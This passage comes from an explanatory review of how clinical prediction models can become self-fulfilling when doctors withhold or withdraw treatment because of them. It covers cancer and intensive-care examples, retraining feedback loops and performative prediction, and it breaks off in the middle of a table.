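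Nur, Quaresma and colleagues (2015), in *Inequalities in non-small cell lung cancer treatment and mortality*, studied surgery in 192,657 English patients with the most common type of lung cancer. About 10% had an operation intended to cure them. The other patients had 14 times the odds of dying within a year, but the adjustment for differences between patients left out the stage of the cancer, and surgeons mainly operate on early tumours. The comparison between areas is less vulnerable to this problem. Of the 32 areas with unusually little surgery, 22 had above-average mortality, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

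Age strongly affects who receives treatment. Barclay, McPhail and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotherapy and radiotherapy use in patients with lung cancer*, studied 279,036 patients in Australia, Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom. Among patients under 65, 51% received chemotherapy, compared with 4% of those aged 85 or over. In Scotland, the odds of receiving it were about 50 times lower in the oldest group than in the youngest, compared with about seven times lower in Ontario. The reasons for these differences are unclear. If a model uses age as a predictor, the effect it assigns to age partly reflects how age affects the disease and partly how age affects treatment, and the second part may not carry over from Scotland to Ontario.

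*Are older patients with non-small cell lung cancer receiving optimal care?* found a pattern that fits this explanation. In early-stage disease, older patients received less treatment and were more likely to die of their cancer. In advanced disease, where doctors readily treated older patients, survival did not differ by age. But advanced lung cancer kills most people quickly at any age, which leaves less room for survival to differ by age. Some older patients with early tumours may also have been too frail for surgery.

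The evidence on cancer is weaker than the evidence on cardiac arrest. It comes mainly from comparing places that may differ in how many patients they treat, but also in how early they diagnose cancer and how well they treat it. The cancer studies have no group like the Korean and Italian patients whose life support continued, and no case-by-case review like the one specialists made of 1,431 deaths. They support the claim that treatment decisions affect recorded survival, but because they did not test any prognostic models, they do not show how far a model's predictions are off.

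### Estimating fitness that nobody recorded

Oncologists choose treatments partly by how fit a patient seems, and fitter patients also live longer. If the data do not fully capture fitness, they violate the condition of no unmeasured confounding. Van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues (2022), in *Individual treatment effect estimation in the presence of unobserved confounding using proxies*, developed PROTECT, a method for this problem, and applied it to stage III lung cancer. The method uses proxies, recorded measurements that imperfectly reflect overall fitness. One is performance status, a score for how well a patient copes with everyday activities.

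Adjusting for performance status in the usual way would leave some of the bias, because two patients may have the same score even though one is visibly stronger, and the oncologist may treat the stronger one more aggressively. A proxy method instead treats fitness as a hidden variable that affects the proxies, the treatment decision and survival. It estimates the distribution of fitness from the relationships among the recorded variables, then estimates the effect of treatment at a given level of fitness. The result depends on assumptions about how the proxies relate to fitness, and on fitness being the only important factor missing from the data.

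Researchers can test such methods against randomised trials. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) describes a method that infers a hidden prognostic factor from survival data and balances it between treatment groups. One test compares the resulting treatment effects with those from trials. Another applies the method to trial data, where random assignment should already have balanced the hidden factor, so adjusting for it should change little. Passing both tests would support the estimate of the average treatment effect, but both this method and PROTECT still require positivity.

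### The Manchester score

Small cell lung cancer is aggressive and makes up about 15% to 20% of lung cancers. Cerny, Blair and colleagues (1987), in *Pretreatment prognostic factors and scoring system in 407 small-cell lung cancer patients*, tested 61 pretreatment findings and built a score from six of them: tumour stage, performance status, and blood levels of lactate dehydrogenase, sodium, alkaline phosphatase and bicarbonate. The score, known as the Manchester score, sorts patients into three groups by prognosis. All the long-term survivors were in the group with the best prognosis, and nobody in the group with the worst prognosis lived longer than a year.

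Cerny and colleagues suggested that the score could help researchers design new treatment strategies and compare studies. The review *Treatment options for small cell lung cancer* reports that doctors frequently use the score to judge a patient's prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite it as a real case in which a bad forecast is a reason to treat less. They describe its purpose as sparing patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

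All 407 patients received intensive chemotherapy, so decisions to withhold it cannot have distorted the recorded outcomes. The Manchester score shares this strength with the max-ICH score for brain haemorrhage. But it predicts survival with chemotherapy, and whether chemotherapy is futile depends on how much longer patients live with it than without it. A patient who would live ten months with chemotherapy and three without belongs in the group with the worst prognosis, where nobody survives a year, yet would lose seven months if doctors withheld treatment. Cerny and colleagues had no untreated patients for comparison, so their data cannot show who benefits least.

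Other data suggest that chemotherapy has a substantial average benefit. *How do patient and hospital features influence outcomes in small-cell lung cancer* analysed 7,782 English patients, half of whom died within 182 days. After adjustment for features including stage, performance status and other illnesses, patients who had received chemotherapy were dying at about half the rate of the others at any given time. Unrecorded differences in fitness probably explain part of this gap. The average also doesn't show whether patients with the worst Manchester scores benefit.

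Hagmann, Zippelius and Rothschild (2022), in *Validation of Pretreatment Prognostic Factors and Prognostic Staging Systems*, tested eight scores on 92 patients in Basel. Only two, including the Manchester score, were significantly associated with survival, and Hagmann and colleagues recommend simple clinical and laboratory findings instead of complex scores. These patients had also received chemotherapy, so the study supports the Manchester score's ability to rank treated patients but does not show that the group with the worst prognosis can safely go untreated.

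Neither study of the score measured how often oncologists withhold chemotherapy because of it, or what happens to those patients. If oncologists withhold chemotherapy from patients it would have helped, the group with the worst predicted survival will die sooner, and the score will seem to separate patients with good and bad prospects better than before.

### A hypothetical radiotherapy model

van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this danger with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,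 and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all. The hospital now treats only the patients who do not benefit.

The following numbers are invented. Each group has 100 patients, and the model's predictions match the original survival rates of 60% and 40%.

| | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Survivors when everyone is treated | 60 | 40 | 100 (50%) |
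| Survivors when only slow tumours are treated | 60 | 20 | 80 (40%) |

When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better prediction and the share of deceased patients who had the worse one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use this formula in their proofs.

Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours, and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones:

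AUC = (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60

Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours, and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones:

AUC = (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because all 20 had the worse prediction. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose instead that radiotherapy had been shortening the lives of patients with fast-growing tumours, and 50 of them survive without it. Overall survival rises from 50% to 55%, but the two groups are now harder to tell apart, and the AUC falls to 0.55. van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

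### The conditions for harm

The general result concerns a single yes-or-no feature, x, such as whether the tumour is fast-growing. A model f(x) predicts the chance of an outcome, and doctors treat patients whose predicted chance is above a threshold λ. Write π₀(x) for the old treatment policy and π_f(x) for the new one, each equal to 1 if doctors treat patients of type x and 0 if they do not. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

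- The old policy was the same for everyone, either "treat all" or "treat none".
- The new policy treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. This second definition is technical and differs from the everyday meaning, because it also covers models that improve outcomes.

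Under these assumptions the treatment changes for only one group. The model is harmful if that group loses a treatment that helped it, or gains one that hurts it. The AUC rises if the change moves the two groups' outcomes further apart. Suppose the model predicts survival and the treatment improves survival in both groups. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the worse forecast loses the treatment, and its survival drops further below the other group's. If they used to treat nobody, the group with the better forecast gains the treatment, and its survival rises further above the other group's. The AUC rises in both cases, but more patients die in the first case and fewer die in the second.

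The table covers every case in which outcomes change. It also includes models that predict a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and that doctors use to identify high-risk people for treatment.

| Predicted outcome | Who is treated under the new policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Patients with the better forecast | Treat all | Harmful | Beneficial |
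| Good, such as survival | Patients with the better forecast | Treat none | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at higher risk | Treat all | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at higher risk | Treat none | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row. Statins belong in the last row if nobody took them before. When high-risk people start taking a drug that works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls.

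These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so a model with an excellent AUC in the original data can be as harmful as one with a poor AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated different treatment effects and group sizes. The AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose even without extreme treatment effects, in some cases by more than 0.1.

### What calibration shows

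Calibration does change in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% now survive. For patients with slow tumours, the prediction of 60% is still right. In general, the change in a group's outcome is

[π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)]

This is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. For fast tumours it is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20, a fall of 20 percentage points. For slow tumours it is zero, because treatment does not change.

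A second theorem follows from this formula. A model that was well calibrated on past data stays well calibrated in use only if, for every group, one of the two factors is zero, meaning that either doctors treat the group as they did before or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is not useful for treatment decisions.

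That conclusion is too strong when the purpose is to spare patients a futile treatment. If chemotherapy does nothing for patients with the worst Manchester scores, withholding it spares them the side effects while leaving their survival unchanged and the score well calibrated. The theorem does not account for this benefit because it covers only the predicted outcome, here survival. For a score like this, stable calibration after doctors stop treating the worst group would be a good sign.

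Poor calibration after deployment is also ambiguous. In the version of the example where radiotherapy did harm, survival among patients with fast tumours rises from 40% to 50%, and the prediction of 40% is wrong again. The direction of the error distinguishes the two versions only if nothing else has changed, such as the other care the hospital provides. And if the hospital responds by updating the prediction for fast tumours to 20%, the model is well calibrated again while the patients still go without a treatment that helps them. (Repeated retraining can make this problem worse.)

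### Where the theorems stop

With more than two groups, the table can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, 1,000 patients all used to receive a treatment. A model correctly predicts their survival, and doctors then stop giving the treatment to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%.

| Predicted survival | Patients | Survivors before | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|
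| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 230 |

The treatment did nothing for the largest group but helped the middle one a great deal. Thirty more patients die, and the AUC falls from 0.63 to 0.58 because the middle group now does worse than the group the model ranks below it. Yet the first row of the table of cases would classify this policy as beneficial. Real models usually produce many different predictions, so a hospital should not rely on the table to decide whether a model is safe. van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the extension to such models for future work. They offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals have already introduced without proper testing.

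Calibration can also mislead when patients with the same prediction respond differently to treatment. If a new policy withholds treatment from patients with a predicted survival of 40%, survival might fall by ten percentage points in half of them and rise by ten points in the other half. The group's average would stay at 40%, and the model would still appear well calibrated, although the policy had harmed half the group.

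Barclay and colleagues' figures on chemotherapy show that the assumption of a uniform old policy is also unrealistic in cancer. If doctors previously treated some patients in each group, a new rule can change treatment in both. Suppose doctors used to give radiotherapy to half of each group, and now give it to everyone with a slow tumour and to nobody with a fast one. As before, 40% of patients with fast tumours survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. This time radiotherapy also helps patients with slow tumours, 60% of whom survive with it. If 50% of patients with slow tumours survive without it, the new rule lowers overall survival from 42.5% to 40%. If only 30% do, the rule raises overall survival from 37.5% to 40%. The AUC rises to 0.71 in both cases.

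A model counts as harmful only if patients do worse than under past practice, and this is the definition's most important limit for decisions about life support. Suppose the hospital had never given radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours. The model would then predict 20% survival for them, and using it to withhold radiotherapy would change nothing. The model would be harmless by definition, and its AUC would remain at 0.71 and its calibration perfect. But 20 of every 100 patients with fast tumours would still die when treatment could have saved them. A cardiac arrest model that recommends withdrawing life support only when doctors already do so is harmless in the same sense, even if some of those patients could have recovered.

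If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, the treatment may therefore be futile, or the model may be repeating an old mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* makes a related distinction between *transformative* prophecies, which change the outcome, and *operative* ones, which change only how it comes about. A prediction of death is operative if it leads doctors to withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway. The article argues that operative prophecies also matter, because all self-fulfilling prophecies make it harder to learn whether the prediction was right.

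*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could help only if doctors have treated some similar patients despite a bad forecast.

### A trial of predictions that prompt a conversation

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of a model. Some doctors, chosen at random, get access to the model and others do not, and researchers compare the average outcomes of all their patients. Such trials are uncommon, although predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*.

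One exception is a study at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a model that used health records to predict each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The predictions were meant to prompt clinicians to have serious illness conversations, in which they discuss a patient's prognosis, goals and treatment preferences. Most cancer patients die without a record of such a conversation, partly because oncologists tend to overestimate how long their patients will live.

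Every week, clinicians received an email that compared their number of conversations with their colleagues' and linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk, provided that risk was at least 10%. Unless they had opted out, clinicians also received a text reminder on the morning of each appointment. All clinics started without these prompts and adopted them in random order over 16 weeks, so early adopters could be compared with clinics that were still waiting.

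In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported the results for 20,506 patients after 40 weeks.

| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, appointments with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation, appointments with other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
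| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

The increase in conversations is convincing, and it also occurred among patients the model had not flagged. The trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the emails and reminders.

The fall in treatment near death is less certain. The raw figures correspond to 30% lower odds of treatment, but adjusting for clinic and time period gives 75% lower odds, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Among high-risk patients who died, the share treated in their last 14 days fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompts did not significantly change intensive care use, hospice use or deaths in hospital.

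By the end of the study, 35.2% of the patients the model flagged as high-risk had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. Almost two-thirds of those flagged were still alive. A mistaken flag may do little harm if it leads to a conversation the patient would have benefited from anyway. But if doctors had used the same 10% threshold to withhold chemotherapy, they would have withheld it from many people with a good chance of living much longer.

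A later trial with 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested prompts for clinicians, patients or both. Prompting both led to only marginally more recorded conversations than an active control. The effect of such prompts therefore seems to depend on what clinics already do.

Neither trial shows whether the conversations affected how long patients lived. In the Pennsylvania trial, the results for end-of-life care include only patients who died. If a conversation led someone to stop chemotherapy that would have kept them alive for another year, and they died a month later, they would appear in the results as a patient who avoided treatment near death. Many patients may prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, but Manz and colleagues did not measure quality of life or distress. To detect the kind of harm in the radiotherapy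 example, a trial would have to compare survival among all patients, including those still alive when it ended.

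## Intensive care: mortality models that learn from their own effects

Researchers have built many models that predict death in intensive care, where mortality is high and data are plentiful. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals use few of these models and that there is little evidence that they improve patient outcomes. Developers mostly test their models on past records, often from other hospitals.

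### A typical recent model

Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted death in hospital for adults in intensive care with strokes, head injuries, prolonged seizures and other severe neurological conditions. They used data on 6,842 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston, and kept a fifth of these patients out of training. They then tested the model on 5,236 patients from eICU, a database from hospitals across the United States. The 27 predictors all came from the first 24 hours in intensive care. The best of the six types of model combines many decision trees.

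| | Boston patients kept out of training | eICU patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,368 | 5,236 |
| Deaths in hospital | 203 | 686 |
| AUC | 0.841 | 0.801 |
| Share of deaths flagged as high risk | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| Share of flagged patients who survived | 63.0% | 69.7% |

Cheng and colleagues say that nobody should use the model alone to justify a do-not-resuscitate order or withdrawal of treatment, partly because about 70% of the flagged eICU patients survived. That figure depends on the threshold they chose for flagging patients, and a higher one would have flagged fewer survivors.

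Their other reason would apply at any threshold. The two databases did not record treatment limitations consistently enough to separate deaths that followed a limitation from deaths despite full treatment. The model may therefore partly reproduce past decisions to withdraw treatment. Even if 95% of flagged patients had died, some of those who died might have survived with continued treatment.

Three of the predictors are treatments: ventilation, drugs that raise blood pressure, and dialysis. The model generally predicts a higher risk of death for patients on a ventilator. If doctors decide on the first day not to ventilate a dying patient, the model may rate that patient as less ill than a similar patient on a ventilator.

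The eICU database contains some information about early limits on treatment. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* used the database to compare actual deaths with the predictions of APACHE IVa, a standard severity score, for 136,236 admissions of all kinds.

| Treatment status in the first 24 hours | Admissions | Predicted mortality | Actual mortality |
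|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 117,377 | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Limit on resuscitation | 11,929 | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Partial withdrawal | 689 | 26.2% | 31.9% |
| Comfort care only | 878 | 39.6% | 74.1% |
| Not recorded | 5,363 | 11.2% | 8.8% |

Patients with an early treatment limitation made up 9.9% of admissions but 33% of deaths. As with the ICH score, predicted mortality was too high for fully treated patients and too low for the others, some of whom were probably sicker than their scores suggested. A developer could use these records to test a model separately on patients with and without an early limitation, but this would still miss every withdrawal of treatment after the first day.

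### Why a second database may not reveal the problem

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients arrive at a hospital in deep coma, and 40 would die even with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 50 of the 100, chosen without regard to their prospects. All 50 die, and so do 20 of the other 50, so a model trained on these records predicts a 70% risk of death.

If a second hospital has similar patients and the same habits, 70 of its 100 patients also die, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. At a third hospital, where doctors never withdraw life support, 40 die and the prediction is too high. An external test can therefore reveal contaminated labels only if treatment decisions differ between the two datasets. Cheng and colleagues point out that both of their databases reflect American practice.

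*Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores* discusses scores that predict survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital. Teams often stop resuscitation when they judge it futile, so the recorded deaths partly reflect their judgement. The data also leave out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, which may make survival look too high. A standard duration for resuscitation attempts would reduce the effect of the teams' judgement, but Swedish hospitals have no such standard.

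A model's poor performance in another country would not prove that treatment decisions were the cause, either. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, a model trained on MIMIC data had an AUC of 0.489 in Amsterdam, about the same as guessing. Retraining on local data raised it to 0.974 for predictions made close to the outcome. The part of the model that needed retraining processes changes in vital signs over time, which suggests that differences in the measurements mattered. But retraining would also have fitted the model to the Amsterdam doctors' habits in withdrawing treatment, and it is impossible to tell from the higher AUC how much of the improvement came from that.

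### Three rounds of retraining

The radiotherapy example showed that a model can do harm the first time doctors use it. Retraining the model can make that harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and has serious complications, so a hospital might withhold it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

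In their example, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, doctors follow the rule and don't offer ECMO to such patients, and the patients die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no newly treated patients whose outcomes would show it.

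The loop still occurs if doctors make some exceptions. In the following hypothetical example, 100 such patients arrive in each period, nobody survives without ECMO, and the patients who receive it are typical of the whole group.

| Period | Survival with ECMO | Patients given ECMO | Survivors | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–20 | 9% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 2020–25 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 4% |
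| 2025–30 | 40% | 5 | 2 | 2% |

Survival with ECMO more than quadruples while the model's prediction falls from 9% to 2%. If doctors had given everyone ECMO, 16 more patients would have survived in the second period and 38 more in the third.

A developer who looked only at treated patients would find the improvement, but with less and less certainty. Four survivors out of 20 are compatible with a true survival rate from about 6% to 44%, and two out of five with a rate from 5% to 85%.

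Chance alone can start the loop. Suppose true survival with ECMO is 12%, so these patients should qualify. In a sample of 100, there is a 23% chance that nine or fewer survive. The model's prediction then falls below 10%, doctors stop offering ECMO, and no new data on survival with ECMO are collected from these patients to correct the mistake. If chance instead produces 15 survivors, doctors continue to offer ECMO and later data bring the estimate back towards 12%. Retraining therefore corrects optimistic errors more readily than pessimistic ones.

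The 10% rule also has the same weakness as the Manchester score, because predicted survival does not measure how much a patient gains from treatment. The rule favours a patient whose chance of survival is 60% with ECMO and 55% without it over one whose chance is 9% with it and zero without it, even though ECMO raises the second patient's chance by more. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that ECMO could be futile for a patient at high risk of death who has end-stage heart failure and cannot have a heart transplant, but might benefit other patients at equally high risk.

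### When a warning prevents the outcome

The opposite loop occurs when doctors respond to a high predicted risk with more treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent some of the predicted emergencies. The model then appears to overestimate risk, and the hospital might abandon it even though its warnings helped patients.

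Retraining can also remove a useful warning. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would develop low blood pressure without early treatment, and treatment prevents half of these cases. The model predicts a 60% risk, and doctors treat everyone above 50%, so only 30 patients develop the problem. After retraining on these outcomes, the model predicts a 30% risk and gives no warning. Doctors then don't treat the next 100 patients early, so 60 develop low blood pressure, and another retraining brings the warning back.

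*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated such effects using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how well their response worked. They set each model's threshold to flag 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients the model did not flag. After one retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.

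A mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a different model, for kidney injury, had influenced care. A hospital could therefore distort the data for a new model without having used an earlier version of it.

The study found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. Such records would help separate a model's effects from other changes in care only if they also show whether the prediction changed what the doctor did. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers also advised developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital beforehand.

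### What a stable model is

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. A loss function, ℓ, measures the error of each prediction. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

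PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest possible performative risk. A model with weights θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other weights would fit the data from its own use better:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

Under the second definition, the developer compares models on fixed data, as in ordinary retraining. Retraining a stable model therefore returns the same model.

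Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. A treatment threshold can violate the last condition, because a change in predicted survival from 10.1% to 9.9% may decide whether a patient gets ECMO. Retraining may then alternate between models forever, as in the sepsis example.

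Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case in which part of the outcome does not depend on the model and the rest is proportional to its prediction:

next prediction = s + k × current prediction

Here s is the outcome rate without the model's influence, and k is the strength of the feedback. In an invented example, 40% of a group of patients died before the hospital had a model, so s is 0.40. In the withdrawal loop, for every 100 patients, each ten points of predicted risk lead doctors to withdraw life support from five more who would otherwise have survived (k = 0.5). In the warning loop, each ten points lead to extra care that saves five more per 100 (k = −0.5).

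| Model | Predicted death rate, withdrawal loop | Predicted death rate, warning loop |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 20% |
| Third | 70% | 30% |
| Fourth | 75% | 25% |
| Stable model, s / (1 − k) | 80% | 26.7% |

The stable model in the withdrawal loop is perfectly calibrated. It predicts that 80% of patients will die, and 80% do, but half of those deaths happen only because doctors acted on the predictions. A hospital might be reassured to see its model stop changing after several updates.

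The performatively optimal model would be even worse for these patients. If the model predicted certain death for everyone, 90% would die. Its average squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model, because an outcome that nearly always happens is easy to predict. Performative risk measures prediction error, so minimising it does not necessarily keep patients alive.

In the warning loop, deaths fall from 40% with no model to 26.7% with the stable model. But if the hospital had never retrained the first model, its prediction of 40% would have kept prompting the extra care, and only 20% of patients would have died. The first model would then look badly calibrated, because it would predict twice as many deaths as occurred.

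*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can even have the highest possible performative risk. It also gives an example in which the average outcome always equals the model's prediction, so every model is stable and stability cannot help in choosing between them.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines retraining in health care. It assumes that a higher predicted risk leads to more of an intervention that lowers the risk, as in the warning loop. There is then exactly one stable prediction for each type of patient. Retraining either approaches this prediction, alternating above and below it, or ends up switching between two values. Even when the predictions settle, the resulting interventions generally don't prevent as many bad outcomes as the available resources would allow.

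Their assumption excludes withdrawal of treatment, where a higher predicted risk of death leads to less care. When care is withdrawn in this way, more than one prediction can be stable. In the ECMO example with a true survival rate of 12%, predictions of 12% and 0% survival are both stable, and the first few years of data may determine which one the hospital reaches.

### Undoing the model's influence

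Hardt shows that a developer can sometimes calculate the strength of the feedback, k, from three successive models. In the withdrawal loop, the prediction rose by 20 points and then by 10, so k is 10/20, or 0.5. The death rate without the model's influence is therefore 60 − 0.5 × 40, or 40%. This calculation works only if the feedback is constant and nothing else changes between updates, which is unlikely over several years of intensive care.

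Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a hold-out group, a random set of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate a score. Data from these patients show what happens without the model, but the patients also miss any benefit from it. Doctors would have to treat these patients without being influenced by what they had learned from the model about similar patients.

Both methods remove only the model's influence. The 40% who died before the hospital had a model may include patients whose doctors withdrew life support on their own judgement. If so, the corrected prediction is still the risk under the old practice, which may be higher than the risk if treatment continued.

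Miller and colleagues propose a more active approach, in which developers deploy randomly chosen models to learn how people respond, then use the results to choose a better one. An online platform might be able to do this, but a hospital could not ethically show doctors random forecasts of death to see how often they would stop treatment.

### Finding withdrawals in old records

If developers knew which deaths followed withdrawal, they could at least separate the deaths that Cheng and colleagues had to combine. Reading every patient's notes takes too long for large databases. Clive, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, trained models to identify these deaths automatically, using discharge summaries and billing codes from Beth Israel Deaconess and Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group.

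The researchers first labelled 3,000 patients by hand, following a protocol they had developed with four neurologists. They identified 938 patients who had been comatose after a cardiac arrest, 444 of whom (47.3%) had died after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. They then turned each summary into a list of yes-or-no entries for key terms, such as "CMO" (comfort measures only), and trained one random forest to find comatose cardiac arrest patients and another to find deaths after withdrawal.

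| Hospital used for training | Hospital used for testing | Withdrawal deaths found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both, different patients | 212 of 219 | 0.992 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | Mass General Brigham | 31 of 181 | 0.903 |
| Mass General Brigham | Beth Israel Deaconess | 23 of 38 | 0.888 |

The method worked very well when both hospitals had supplied training data, with only 13 false alarms among 259 patients without a withdrawal. It missed most withdrawals at Mass General Brigham when trained only at Beth Israel Deaconess, which supplied just 94 training patients. Clive and colleagues also blame differences in how the hospitals word their notes. The AUC stayed fairly high, so the model still ranked most patients correctly. Setting a new threshold for each hospital might therefore recover many of the missed cases, but the researchers did not try this.

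Of the 444 patients who died after withdrawal, 189 (42.6%) died within three days of admission, despite the 72-hour guideline. Some of these early withdrawals may have had other reasons, such as organ failure or the patient's known wishes, but the method cannot distinguish between reasons. Clive and colleagues intend the method for research on past patients and say that it is not ready to guide care.

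With such labels, the developer of a mortality model could report how many deaths followed withdrawal and test the model separately on the remaining patients. They could also censor patients at withdrawal or compare several ways of filling in their outcomes, as the cardiac arrest researchers did. A hospital could check whether withdrawals became earlier or more common after it introduced a model. These checks would show how many outcomes are in doubt, though not how many of the patients would have recovered.

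Errors in the labels could mislead researchers. At a hospital where the method found only 17% of withdrawals, they might conclude that doctors rarely withdrew treatment and use its patients as a comparison group, as others have used patients in South Korea. Clive and colleagues also excluded summaries of 500 words or fewer, which removed 80% of the notes, so the results may not apply to hospitals where summaries are usually short.

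The method covers only deaths after withdrawal, so it would miss the ECMO patients in the retraining example. Their doctors never started ECMO, and a discharge summary may not mention that anyone considered it.

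## Supervising AI advisors when the true outcome is hidden

Some developers avoid the problem of unknown outcomes by training systems to predict what doctors would decide instead of whether the patient would recover. The training labels are doctors' stated choices, so treatment's effect on patient outcomes doesn't contaminate them.

### Predicting the decision instead of the outcome

Behaviour Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT), from the Dutch company Councyl, estimates the share of experts who would choose each option for a new patient. In *BAIT* (2021), ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues adapted it from methods that economists use to forecast consumers' choices. Experts say what they would do in a series of hypothetical cases, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they gave to each fact about the patient.

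In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026), Thoral, de Metz and colleagues applied the method to life support at two Amsterdam hospitals. Intensive care doctors first chose 12 criteria, such as age, frailty and whether the patient would accept a future disability. Of the 75 doctors invited, 36 completed the experiment. Each doctor judged 25 invented patients, choosing whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it.

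The choice model gives each option a score, U. It multiplies the level of each criterion by its weight and adds the products to a constant. Withdrawal always scores 0. The estimated share of doctors who would choose an option is

share = exp(U of that option) / [exp(U of continuing) + exp(U of the trial) + exp(0)]

The published weights are enough to work through an invented case. A slightly frail patient of 70 is not improving. Doctors expect mild heart problems, moderate lung problems and some neurological disability, and the family thinks the patient might accept this outcome. Continuing treatment scores 1.85, and the one-week trial scores 1.38. The table shows the resulting shares and how they change if the patient's age or wishes are different.

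| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
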